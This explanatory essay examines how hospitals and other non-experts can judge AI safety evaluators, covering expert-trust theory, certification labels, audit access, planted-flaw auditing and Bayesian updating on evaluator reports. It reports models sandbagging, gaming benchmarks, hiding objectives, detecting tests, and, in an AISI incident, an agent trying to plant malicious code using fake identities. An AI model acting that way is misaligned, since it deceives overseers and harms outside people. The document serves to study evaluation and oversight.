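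Evaluators who worry about rare disasters can still make predictions about smaller events that would probably come first. One might forecast that an agent will try to switch off its monitoring about once in every 1,000 test tasks, and others could then check. A correct forecast would make the evaluator more credible on the larger danger, but it would not show whether such attempts are likely to end in disaster, which is often what the experts disagree about.

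### Anderson's criteria

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can work out whom to believe about climate change. She says they should consider the scientists' expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

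Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields and people who publish research in the field, up to the field's leaders. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents. Epistemically responsible scientists answer to other experts by submitting their work to peer review, sharing their data unless they have a good reason not to, and replying to objections. In one of Anderson's examples, someone who denies evolution says that no fossils link one species to another. When a palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading to modern whales, the denier just repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

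This attention to conduct is Anderson's most useful addition for judging AI evaluators. A hospital can find out whether an evaluator corrects its mistakes in public, lets others examine its methods, and replies to criticism. An evaluator that tells the press about a dramatic result before other experts can examine it deserves some suspicion. A refusal to share data is harder to interpret, because the hospital may not be able to tell whether the evaluator is protecting patient privacy or avoiding embarrassment.

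Consensus was the strongest part of Anderson's case on climate change, where the great majority of experts agree. Even there, she expects laypeople to consult surveys of scientists and reviews of the research, which is a lot to ask of someone with a high school education. There is no comparable consensus on whether advanced AI agents are safe, and Anderson advises suspending judgment when consensus is missing. A hospital can do that by not buying the product yet, but a patient whose hospital already uses it has no such choice.

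### Who evaluates the evaluators?

If a hospital cannot judge an evaluator and asks another body to do so, it must then decide whether to believe that body. Asking a third body to vouch for the second raises the same question. Levy makes this objection to relying on experts' opinions of one another. People who disagree about which experts to trust will probably also disagree about who is fit to judge them.

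Goldman's answer starts with track records. Once laypeople have confirmed that a few experts are good, they can reasonably extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* applies a similar idea to whole fields. Most people can't check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash, so they have some reason to trust the profession's licences. A field without visible results can gain credibility from one that has them. Hardly anyone can check a claim in particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

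Accrediting evaluators can therefore stop the regress only if outsiders can see some result of the accreditation. For example, an accreditation body could hide known faults in a set of models, ask evaluators to find them, and publish the scores. A hospital could then see whether accredited evaluators were better at finding faults than unaccredited ones. Without such evidence, accreditation shows only that an evaluator has satisfied other members of the profession.

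With peer criticism, the hospital doesn't have to trust any one judge. If an evaluator's rivals can examine the evidence and would gain from exposing a mistake, a serious mistake is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. But critics need access to the evidence. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that outsiders often have only limited access to AI systems, usually on grounds of trade secrets, privacy or security, and that this makes it easier for developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform. Limited access can also protect careless evaluators, since a report may have escaped criticism only because nobody could check it.

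Results that anyone can check end the regress because no further expert has to vouch for them, but they cover little. For example, a layperson can confirm that a chatbot leaked a patient's record but not, just by looking, that it never will. Checkable results are probably most useful for finding out which accreditors and critics to believe about everything else.

Nguyen worries about fields where none of this works because they have no visible results and no links to fields that do. In such a field, which Nguyen calls a "cognitive island", only an expert can recognise another expert. Nguyen thinks morality and the arts are likely examples. People with poor judgment in these fields tend to choose advisers with the same faults, and the advice then makes their judgment worse, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest.

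Hospitals can check evaluations of a sepsis alert because they find out which patients had sepsis. Forecasts of whether a future AI agent will escape human control are much harder to check. An executive who thinks fears of escape are overblown will probably find the reassuring evaluators more sensible, hire them, and become more confident after reading their reports. Someone convinced that catastrophe is coming can make the same mistake with alarming evaluators.

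Nguyen also describes "cognitive swamps", where tests of expertise exist but are temporarily too obscure for outsiders to use. The example is high finance before the American mortgage market collapsed. Outsiders didn't learn how unreliable the financial experts were until the crash, which is a worrying precedent for AI.

Levy concludes that tests like Goldman's and Anderson's only help people extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the experts they endorse, and someone who trusts other institutions will use the same tests and end up trusting different experts. This seems right about old disputes with well-qualified people on both sides. Levy remarks that if a test could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it. But AI evaluation is new, and many buyers may not yet have asked simple questions, such as which version the evaluator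 tested.

Levy would rather improve the signals people see than teach people to read them better. When societies grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, governments passed laws, and merchants formed trade associations and stock exchanges, so that strangers could deal with one another safely. Levy thinks the public now needs something similar for expert advice.

### Do people respond to the evaluator or to the seal?

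Few people will do much of this checking. Knowles and Richards argued in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public shouldn't have to, as long as auditors have the power to enforce their decisions. In *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), a review of earlier research, Knowles, Richards and Kroeger write that trust can rest on confidence that laws and penalties are enough to keep AI trustworthy. They also report that public anxiety about AI goes with a feeling that the organisations using it operate without restraint. If so, people may care more about whether anyone can punish a developer than about how good its evaluator is. They add that trust in institutions can be less stable than trust between people who know each other.

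Experiments on certification labels, which show that a product has passed an audit, give more direct evidence of how people respond to an evaluator's approval. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the Swiss census. They used a real Swiss label, which a company can get by meeting 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and the fair treatment of users. Outside auditors check that the criteria are met, and a separate committee double-checks their report. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

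The participants considered six imaginary uses of AI, three with low stakes (recommending music, planning routes and comparing prices) and three with high stakes (diagnosing illness, hiring staff and approving loans). The label increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it at both levels of stakes, and the effect was larger when the stakes were high.

The interviews suggest that some of this extra trust was misplaced. People thought a label could ease their worries about privacy and data protection, but it did less to ease their worries about how well the AI performs. A medical AI could keep its data secure and stay online all year while getting diagnoses wrong, so such a label is not a good reason to trust its diagnoses more. The survey also described the AI systems instead of letting people use them, and people who had just seen a label may have guessed what the researchers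 hoped to find.

Other studies have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants understood verification seals least, yet verification was what they most wanted.

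*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of software that gives investment advice, calls the evidence on labels mixed. It cites a 2008 experiment that found no effect, perhaps because participants did not know or understand the label. It also cites a 2020 study in which labels could increase trust in a system up to a point, after which they added nothing. If that holds for AI, labels may be most persuasive on systems that people would otherwise doubt, and a careless evaluator could do the most harm there. The 2025 paper also cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used such software said professional designations or certification were very important in choosing a financial adviser.

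The results of Wischnewski and colleagues suggest that people's response to a seal depends on what they already think of the institution behind it, much as Levy would predict. But an institution can have a better reputation than its work deserves. Researchers could test whether trust follows an evaluator's real quality by showing people seals from a strict evaluator and a lax one, along with the kind of information about each that a real buyer could find. If people trusted both seals equally, the strict evaluator would have gained no additional trust from its extra care.

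Developers could exploit people who respond to any seal by issuing their own. One participant in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, wanted a central body to manage the labels so that companies could not all make up their own, though the interviewees had mixed feelings about the idea. A central body would make seals harder to fake, but if its audits were poor, every product on the market would carry the same misleading mark.

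Experience can correct misplaced trust. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor summarising research on certified AI, people lose trust more sharply when a certified system proves unreliable than when an uncertified one does, because the certificate raised their expectations. A nurse who gets repeated false alarms from a certified sepsis alert will soon stop trusting its seal. But people who rely on a certification that an AI agent will never cause a disaster won't find out it was wrong until a disaster happens.

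## Can evaluators find what matters, and what if they need AI to do it?

An honest and skilled evaluator can still miss the most important flaw. Every test covers only some situations, and the evaluator may see only part of the system. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. To get through the work, evaluators increasingly use other AI models for testing and grading, and someone then has to check whether those models do it well.

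### What tests miss

Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model might receive, so they have to guess which ones will reveal a problem. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such guesses are unreliable for finding failures that typical test questions don't trigger, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular cue. A hospital's chatbot could answer 10,000 ordinary questions correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose whenever a question contains a certain product code. An evaluator who doesn't know about the code would almost certainly miss the problem.

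A model can also do well on a test because its developer trained it for that test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a high school student to the SAT. They add that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often include only work that is easy to grade. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, tried models on its own staff's work instead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Fable came out 17 points ahead when people graded the work by hand.

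Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, sees the same problem in safety testing. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to measure how far a model pursues the goals its developers intended. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control.

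Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is a worse problem than poor coverage, which an evaluator can improve by running more tests. If the model recognises every test, running more will only add examples of good behaviour in tests.

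*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested four models for sabotage. The institute confirmed no cases, but refusals to do the tasks were frequent. A refusal isn't sabotage, but the evaluator doesn't learn what the model would have done if it had gone ahead.

### How much of the system evaluators can see

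Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the system's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and retrain it. "Outside-the-box" access gives the evaluator information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as its training data and the results of internal tests.

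In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside evaluators of the leading companies' private models had only black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued at the time that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. For example, a chatbot may refuse to give instructions for making a poison because the model has learned not to, or because a separate filter blocks the answer. An evaluator with black-box access can't study the two separately, so they can't tell what would happen if the filter failed. Evaluators who can retrain the model can check whether it has harmful abilities that it doesn't normally show, and those who can see the training data can trace a problem to its source.

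Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that stood to gain from wider access, but their argument is technical and other experts can check it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access, treating it as the minimum an informative audit needs. Black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer of the risks that come with deeper access, and show how the system behaves. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

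Some evaluators now have much deeper access than they did in 2024. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said this depth of access had let it put an upper bound on the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". It also thought that regularly assessing a whole company was much more promising than assessing a single model at release.

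But access still varies from one project to the next, even for the same evaluator and developer. As Casper and colleagues concluded, nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had.

### Testing the evaluators with planted flaws

Researchers can test evaluators by giving them a model with a known flaw. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send inputs and read outputs.

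The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team had the restricted access, and that team might have failed anyway. Taylor, Black and colleagues added to the evidence in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They gave auditors models that sandbagged, or deliberately did worse on a test than they could, and black-box access was not enough to identify them. This matters because evaluators often conclude that a model is safe on the grounds that it is too weak to do much harm.

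Experiments with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't be tested again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. The researchers trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model was trained not to confess by a milder method and the other by a stricter one.

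The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. When the investigator could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another AI to write varied text openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of replying as an assistant.

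These averages hide big differences between flaws. In 60 of 64 attempts, the investigator found just by chatting that a model withheld information when users might harm animals. But on one of the models biased against AI regulation, it found the bias in only one of 16 attempts. Some models gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. One tool made these models write the user's side of the conversation, and they invented users who said they came from Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

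Looking inside the models helped less than Casper and colleagues' work might suggest. On the models that were easiest to investigate, tools for doing this raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strictly not to confess, the same tools made the investigator slightly worse. It often failed to interpret the evidence it had. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A tool detected signs of competitive programming inside the model, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have made better use of the clue. The best black-box tools also required more access than an ordinary chat window provides, so the results don't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough.

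The hardest models to investigate were those that had learned from example conversations and been trained more strictly against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of their models most resemble future advanced ones, so a tool that works on the easy cases could give evaluators false confidence.

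Real audits may be harder than the experiment. The investigator was told that there was a behaviour to find, and a planted flaw may be easier to detect than one that develops by itself during training. Since every model had a planted flaw, the success rates also don't show how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 would probably find more, though. So 58% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of flaws that evaluators generally find. But a hospital could ask whether its own evaluator has ever found a planted flaw of the kind it is worried about, and what access the evaluator had.

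### Accepting a conclusion while doubting the method

In its August report, Anthropic estimated the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. It rated the risk in mid-July 2026 as low. In February it had rated the risk as very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody had planted a flaw in these models, so there was no known answer to check the estimate against.

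METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

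One can consistently accept a conclusion and doubt the method behind it. Someone who distrusts a car's alarm can still be sure that a toddler hasn't stolen the car, because toddlers can't drive, but that reason will no longer hold once the child grows up. Anthropic's case rested on several claims, including that its models probably lacked strong hidden capabilities, that training probably hadn't given them severe hidden misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably stop much of the harm. If METR was right about why the risk was low, the case for each more capable model will depend more on the claims METR found less convincing. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about their successors.

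METR had raised similar doubts before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR warned that the evaluations could miss misaligned reasoning, and it based its confidence partly on the models' limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, though it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the model having already been in use for weeks without incident. Someone who read only METR's verdicts would have seen it repeatedly accept Anthropic's conclusion, and would have missed how little of that acceptance came from the tests. In the newsletter piece *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) put both parts of the October verdict in one heading, writing that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

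The October review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They worked under older terms than those for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a high-access November review that also found the risk low.

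### When the test itself goes wrong

In July 2026, some AI agents in AISI's tests targeted real people and organisations. AISI had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in 10 of those runs, nine of which involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure a maintainer. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

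AISI accepted part of the blame. It had left internet access open and switched off the developers' safeguards because it wanted to see everything the models could do. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. But in other runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and a general security alert eventually revealed the problem.

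Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model and the evaluator were both at fault, and neither's fault excuses the other's. AISI was testing these models because they might be dangerous, yet it did not expect what they did. But it deserves credit for publishing a detailed account of its own mistakes, and an evaluator that will report its own failures is more likely to report a developer's.

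Other evaluators have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

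If evaluators make their tests more artificial to avoid such accidents, models may recognise the tests more easily. AISI now plans to keep its tests realistic, but to restrict internet access and monitor the tests as they run. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a follow-up published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to say that they were in a test, so they may be better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

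### Using AI to check AI

After the four incidents with its partner's tests, Anthropic looked for others by searching about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by that search, which would have taken a person about 77 working years at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Part of the evidence about how Claude behaves comes from Claude. A hospital that can't judge a model trusts evaluators, who trust another model to read the transcripts, and someone has to vouch for that model too. If the only people who vouch for it relied on AI themselves, the hospital's trust in the evaluators still depends on trusting AI.

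AI models now do many parts of an evaluator's work. In *AuditBench*, a Claude model wrote the example conversations used to plant the behaviours, another carried out the investigation, and an AI judge decided whether the investigator's guesses were right. Anthropic's August risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its own models.

AI evaluators make mistakes that matter. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If a model grades its own work alongside a rival's, the same preference could decide which wins. AI investigators can also misread evidence. One of the *AuditBench* models grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Some investigators had summaries that described this, but took it for an attempt to please the user. Anthropic's first search for incidents, which also relied on AI, covered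 about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set, which contained the fourth incident, while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

How much this circularity matters depends on the claim. If an AI grader only has to compare a chatbot's answers with a list of correct ones, it hardly matters who made the grader. But if the worry is that Claude models hide bad intentions, approval from another Claude model is weak evidence, because that model may have the same fault. Its criticisms are more useful, since people can check whether each one is correct. For the same reason, Claude's review of the risk report is more useful where it finds problems than where it agrees.

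People can check an AI evaluator without relying on another AI by labelling some of the transcripts themselves and comparing their labels with the AI's. They need to include transcripts that the AI passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not misses. This method works well for common problems but poorly for rare ones. If one in every 1,000 passed transcripts contains a serious problem, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one such transcript (1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26).

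When a problem is rare, evaluators could mix 100 transcripts they know to be bad into the ones the AI reviews and count how many it catches. The AI judge in *AuditBench* was in a strong position because the researchers had planted each behaviour themselves, so it only had to compare the investigator's guesses with a known answer. But an AI that catches all 100 planted cases may still miss a problem nobody thought to plant.

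Human labels help only where people can recognise the right answer. Epoch's staff can judge research like their own, but an evaluator might miss subtle sabotage in a long program written by an AI and label the program safe. If the AI grader agreed, comparing their labels would make the grader look accurate when both were wrong.

A grader from a different developer has the obvious advantage that it isn't judging its own output. How much more it adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If two graders each miss 10% of the bad transcripts, both will miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 10% when they fail on the same transcripts, in which case the second grader adds nothing. Goldman made the same point about the guru and the followers. Models from different companies may well share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text. Evaluators can measure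 the overlap by giving both graders the same planted cases. Where nobody can plant a realistic case or recognise a real one, evaluators can't tell whether two models agree because they are right or because they make the same mistake.

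## How far should a favourable report lower one's estimate of the risk?

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI model it wants to buy is unsafe. An evaluator then tests the model and reports no serious problems. The hospital should lower its estimate, but how far depends on how often the evaluator would give an unsafe model the same report.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the answer. Take the chance, before the report, that the model is unsafe, and multiply it by the chance that an unsafe model would get a clean report. Do the same for a safe model. The new risk is the first product divided by the sum of the two:

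P(unsafe | clean) = P(clean | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / [P(clean | unsafe) × P(unsafe) + P(clean | safe) × P(safe)]

Here P(unsafe) is the chance before the report, called the prior, and P(clean | unsafe) is the chance of a clean report if the model is unsafe. Suppose the evaluator catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The clean report then lowers the risk from 20% to 5.3%:

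(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 0.053

Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 such models, 20 are unsafe and 80 are safe. The evaluator passes 4 of the unsafe ones and 72 of the safe ones, so 4 of the 76 models with clean reports are unsafe.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the prior. The report divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 4.5 whatever the starting estimate, so a hospital that first put the risk at 50% would end at 18.2%, and one that started at 1% would end at 0.2%. Two readers can therefore agree on how strong the report is as evidence and still disagree about whether to buy the model.

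### Captured evaluators and weak ones

An evaluator is captured when its judgments serve the developer it is supposed to judge. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is captured and passes every model. If 20 of 100 models are unsafe, captured evaluators would assess half of the models and pass all of them, 10 unsafe and 40 safe. Honest evaluators would assess the other half and pass 2 of the 10 unsafe models and 36 of the 40 safe ones. Of the 88 models that pass, 12 would be unsafe, so a clean report would lower the estimated risk from 20% to 13.6%.

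The clean report should also make the hospital slightly more suspicious of the evaluator. Captured evaluators wrote 50 of the 88 clean reports, so the chance of capture rises from 50% to 56.8%. A long run of clean reports raises it much further. If the evaluator has passed ten different models of this kind in a row, the chance that it is captured is about 94%. Its clean report on an eleventh would then lower the risk only from 20% to 19.3%.

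Now suppose the evaluator is certainly honest but catches only 30% of unsafe models. It passes 14 of the 20 unsafe models and 72 of the 80 safe ones, so a model that passes still has a 16.3% chance of being unsafe. That is higher than the risk after a clean report from the skilled evaluator who may be captured. A hospital that cares only about how much a clean report lowers the risk should prefer the skilled evaluator unless the chance of capture exceeds about 69%. Asking who paid for a report is therefore not enough, because an evaluator with no ties to anyone may still miss most unsafe models.

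An evaluator can have a low catch rate simply because it checks too little. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), which applies Bayes' rule to limited checks of AI-written documents, gives the example of a document with 40 claims, two of them false. Someone who checks five claims at random will miss both false ones 76% of the time. Measured rates can be poor even when people look hard. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones at one threshold. At those rates, a clean report would lower a 20% risk only to 15.1%.

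### Why an adverse report can keep its force

The skilled, honest evaluator flags 16 of the 20 unsafe models and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so the risk after an adverse report is 16 in 24, or 66.7%. If the evaluator has a 50% chance of being captured, half as many models of each kind are flagged on average, 8 unsafe and 4 safe, and the risk is still 66.7%. A captured evaluator in this example never issues an adverse report, so anyone who reads one knows the evaluator is honest.

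Capture makes adverse reports rarer but no less credible. A lack of skill does make them less credible, and so would a bias in the other direction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the evaluator is an alarmist who flags everything, perhaps to please donors who fear AI. Its adverse reports are then much weaker evidence, but its clean reports are as strong as before.

| Evaluator | Risk after a clean report | Risk after an adverse report |
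|---|---|---|
| Honest, catches 80% | 5.3% | 66.7% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of capture | 13.6% | 66.7% |
| Honest, catches 30% | 16.3% | 42.9% |
| Catches 80%, but with a 50% chance of being an alarmist | 5.3% | 29.0% |

### Partly reliable witnesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a similar model for witnesses and measuring instruments. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes it and compares it with a rival model. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable source is always right, while an unreliable one answers at random, with probability *a* of giving a favourable answer. An evaluator that tosses a coin has *a* = 0.5, and one that passes everything has *a* = 1.

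The reader doesn't know which kind of source wrote the report, so a report changes two beliefs at once, one about the claim and one about the source. Let *h* be the prior chance that the claim is true and *r* the prior chance that the source is reliable. After a favourable report, the chance that the source is reliable is:

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*)

In the hospital's case, the claim is that the model is safe, so *h* is 0.8. Suppose *r*, the prior chance that the evaluator is reliable, is 0.5. If unreliable evaluators decide by coin toss, a clean report raises that chance to 61.5%, because a reliable evaluator would pass 80% of models and an unreliable one only 50%. If unreliable evaluators pass every model, the same report lowers the chance to 44.4%. A favourable report raises trust in its source only when *h* is greater than *a*, the chance that an unreliable source would assert the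 claim.

The estimated risk falls from 20% to 7.7% if unreliable evaluators toss a coin, and to 11.1% if they pass everything. The second figure is lower than the 13.6% above only because Bovens and Hartmann assume that reliable sources never make mistakes. Under that assumption, if an evaluator passes a model and later fails it, the reader must conclude that the evaluator is unreliable and return to 20%. But the evaluator may be honestly correcting a mistake, so a realistic calculation has to allow good evaluators to be wrong sometimes.

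### When a second opinion adds little

Suppose two evaluators, each with a 50% chance of being captured, both pass the model. If capture of one is independent of capture of the other, the two favourable reports lower the estimated risk to 9.1%. If either both are captured or neither is, perhaps because they depend on the same developer for access, the estimate is 12.6%, only slightly below the 13.6% after one report.

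Ten clean reports lower the risk to 0.3% if evaluators are captured independently of one another. If either all ten are captured or none are, the risk after ten clean reports is 15.6%, which is higher than after a single report. Ten honest evaluators, each wrongly flagging one safe model in ten, would probably have raised at least one false alarm, so ten clean reports suggest that the evaluators are captured and that their reports carry no information.

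Updating on the reports one at a time can give the wrong answer. After the first clean report, the risk is 13.6% and the chance of capture is 56.8%. Using those two figures in a second round of Bayes' rule as if they were unrelated gives 9.7%, but the right answer for evaluators captured together is 12.6%. The figures are related because 10 of the 12 unsafe models that got clean reports got them from captured evaluators, so if this model is unsafe, a second clean report was very likely anyway. Merdes and colleagues point out that updating one report at a time loses this connection and can even make the final belief depend on the order in which reports arrive. But they doubt that real people can avoid updating this way, since nobody knows in advance what a source will report later.

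Honest evaluators can fail together too, if they share a blind spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If each of two evaluators misses a share *p* of unsafe models, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the chance that both miss the same one is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that two evaluators' misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they miss exactly the same models. To get a realistic value, Ghanem and Al-Bander use an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If two evaluators each miss 20% of unsafe models, 11% would then get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were unrelated. If their false alarms are equally correlated, two clean reports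 leave the risk at 3.1% instead of 1.2%.

At a correlation of 0.44, adding more judges of the same kind can never provide more than about 2.3 independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander would rather add a checker that shares no learned component with the system under test, such as a hand-written program that anyone can rerun. They warn that the 0.44 comes from judges who scored text, so it may not carry over to audits.

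### Reports that readers never see

A developer that can choose which reports to publish can mislead the public without influencing any evaluator. Suppose it hires three honest evaluators, each of whom catches 80% of unsafe models, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. All three catch an unsafe model 51.2% of the time (0.8³), so an unsafe model gets at least one clean report 48.8% of the time. A safe model does so 99.9% of the time. The risk after the published report is 10.9%, about twice what a reader would estimate if they thought there was only one evaluator. With ten evaluators, it would be 18.2%.

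All three evaluators did honest work, and checking their independence would reveal nothing wrong. The reader needs the two unpublished reports to estimate the risk. If all three reports were favourable, the risk is 0.3%. If the other two were adverse, it is 78.0%, and the developer has published the only favourable report on a model that is probably unsafe.

Developers have done something similar when competing for high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In this case one evaluator tested many versions, instead of many evaluators testing one, but the selection has the same effect because the best of 27 scores is partly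 luck. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking and had run private variants for the study. The paper recommends that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private versions.

The developer might instead hire a single evaluator and withdraw before publication if the result is bad. Readers then see either a clean report or nothing. A clean report is still as strong evidence as before, and the risk after it is 5.3%. But readers lose the warning a bad report would have given them, and how much of it they can recover depends on how they interpret the absence of a report.

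In theory, silence can be as informative as a report. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) describes an argument that economists call unraveling. Suppose everyone knows that every seller has a test result. The seller with the best result publishes it. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the seller with the next best result publishes too, and so on until only the seller with the worst result has nothing to gain by publishing. But this works only if buyers know that the silent sellers have results. If some sellers were never tested, buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are withholding bad results.

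If everyone knew that an evaluator had tested the hospital's model, the developer's silence would mean an adverse report and a risk of 66.7%. If readers know only that half of all developers have their models tested, silence raises the risk from 20% to 29.0%. If they know that only one in ten do, silence raises it to 21.2%. When developers can withdraw without the public knowing, as METR allowed the companies in its 2026 pilot to do, readers have more trouble knowing whether there was ever a result to hide. Developers may also withdraw for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, which makes silence weaker evidence of an adverse report.

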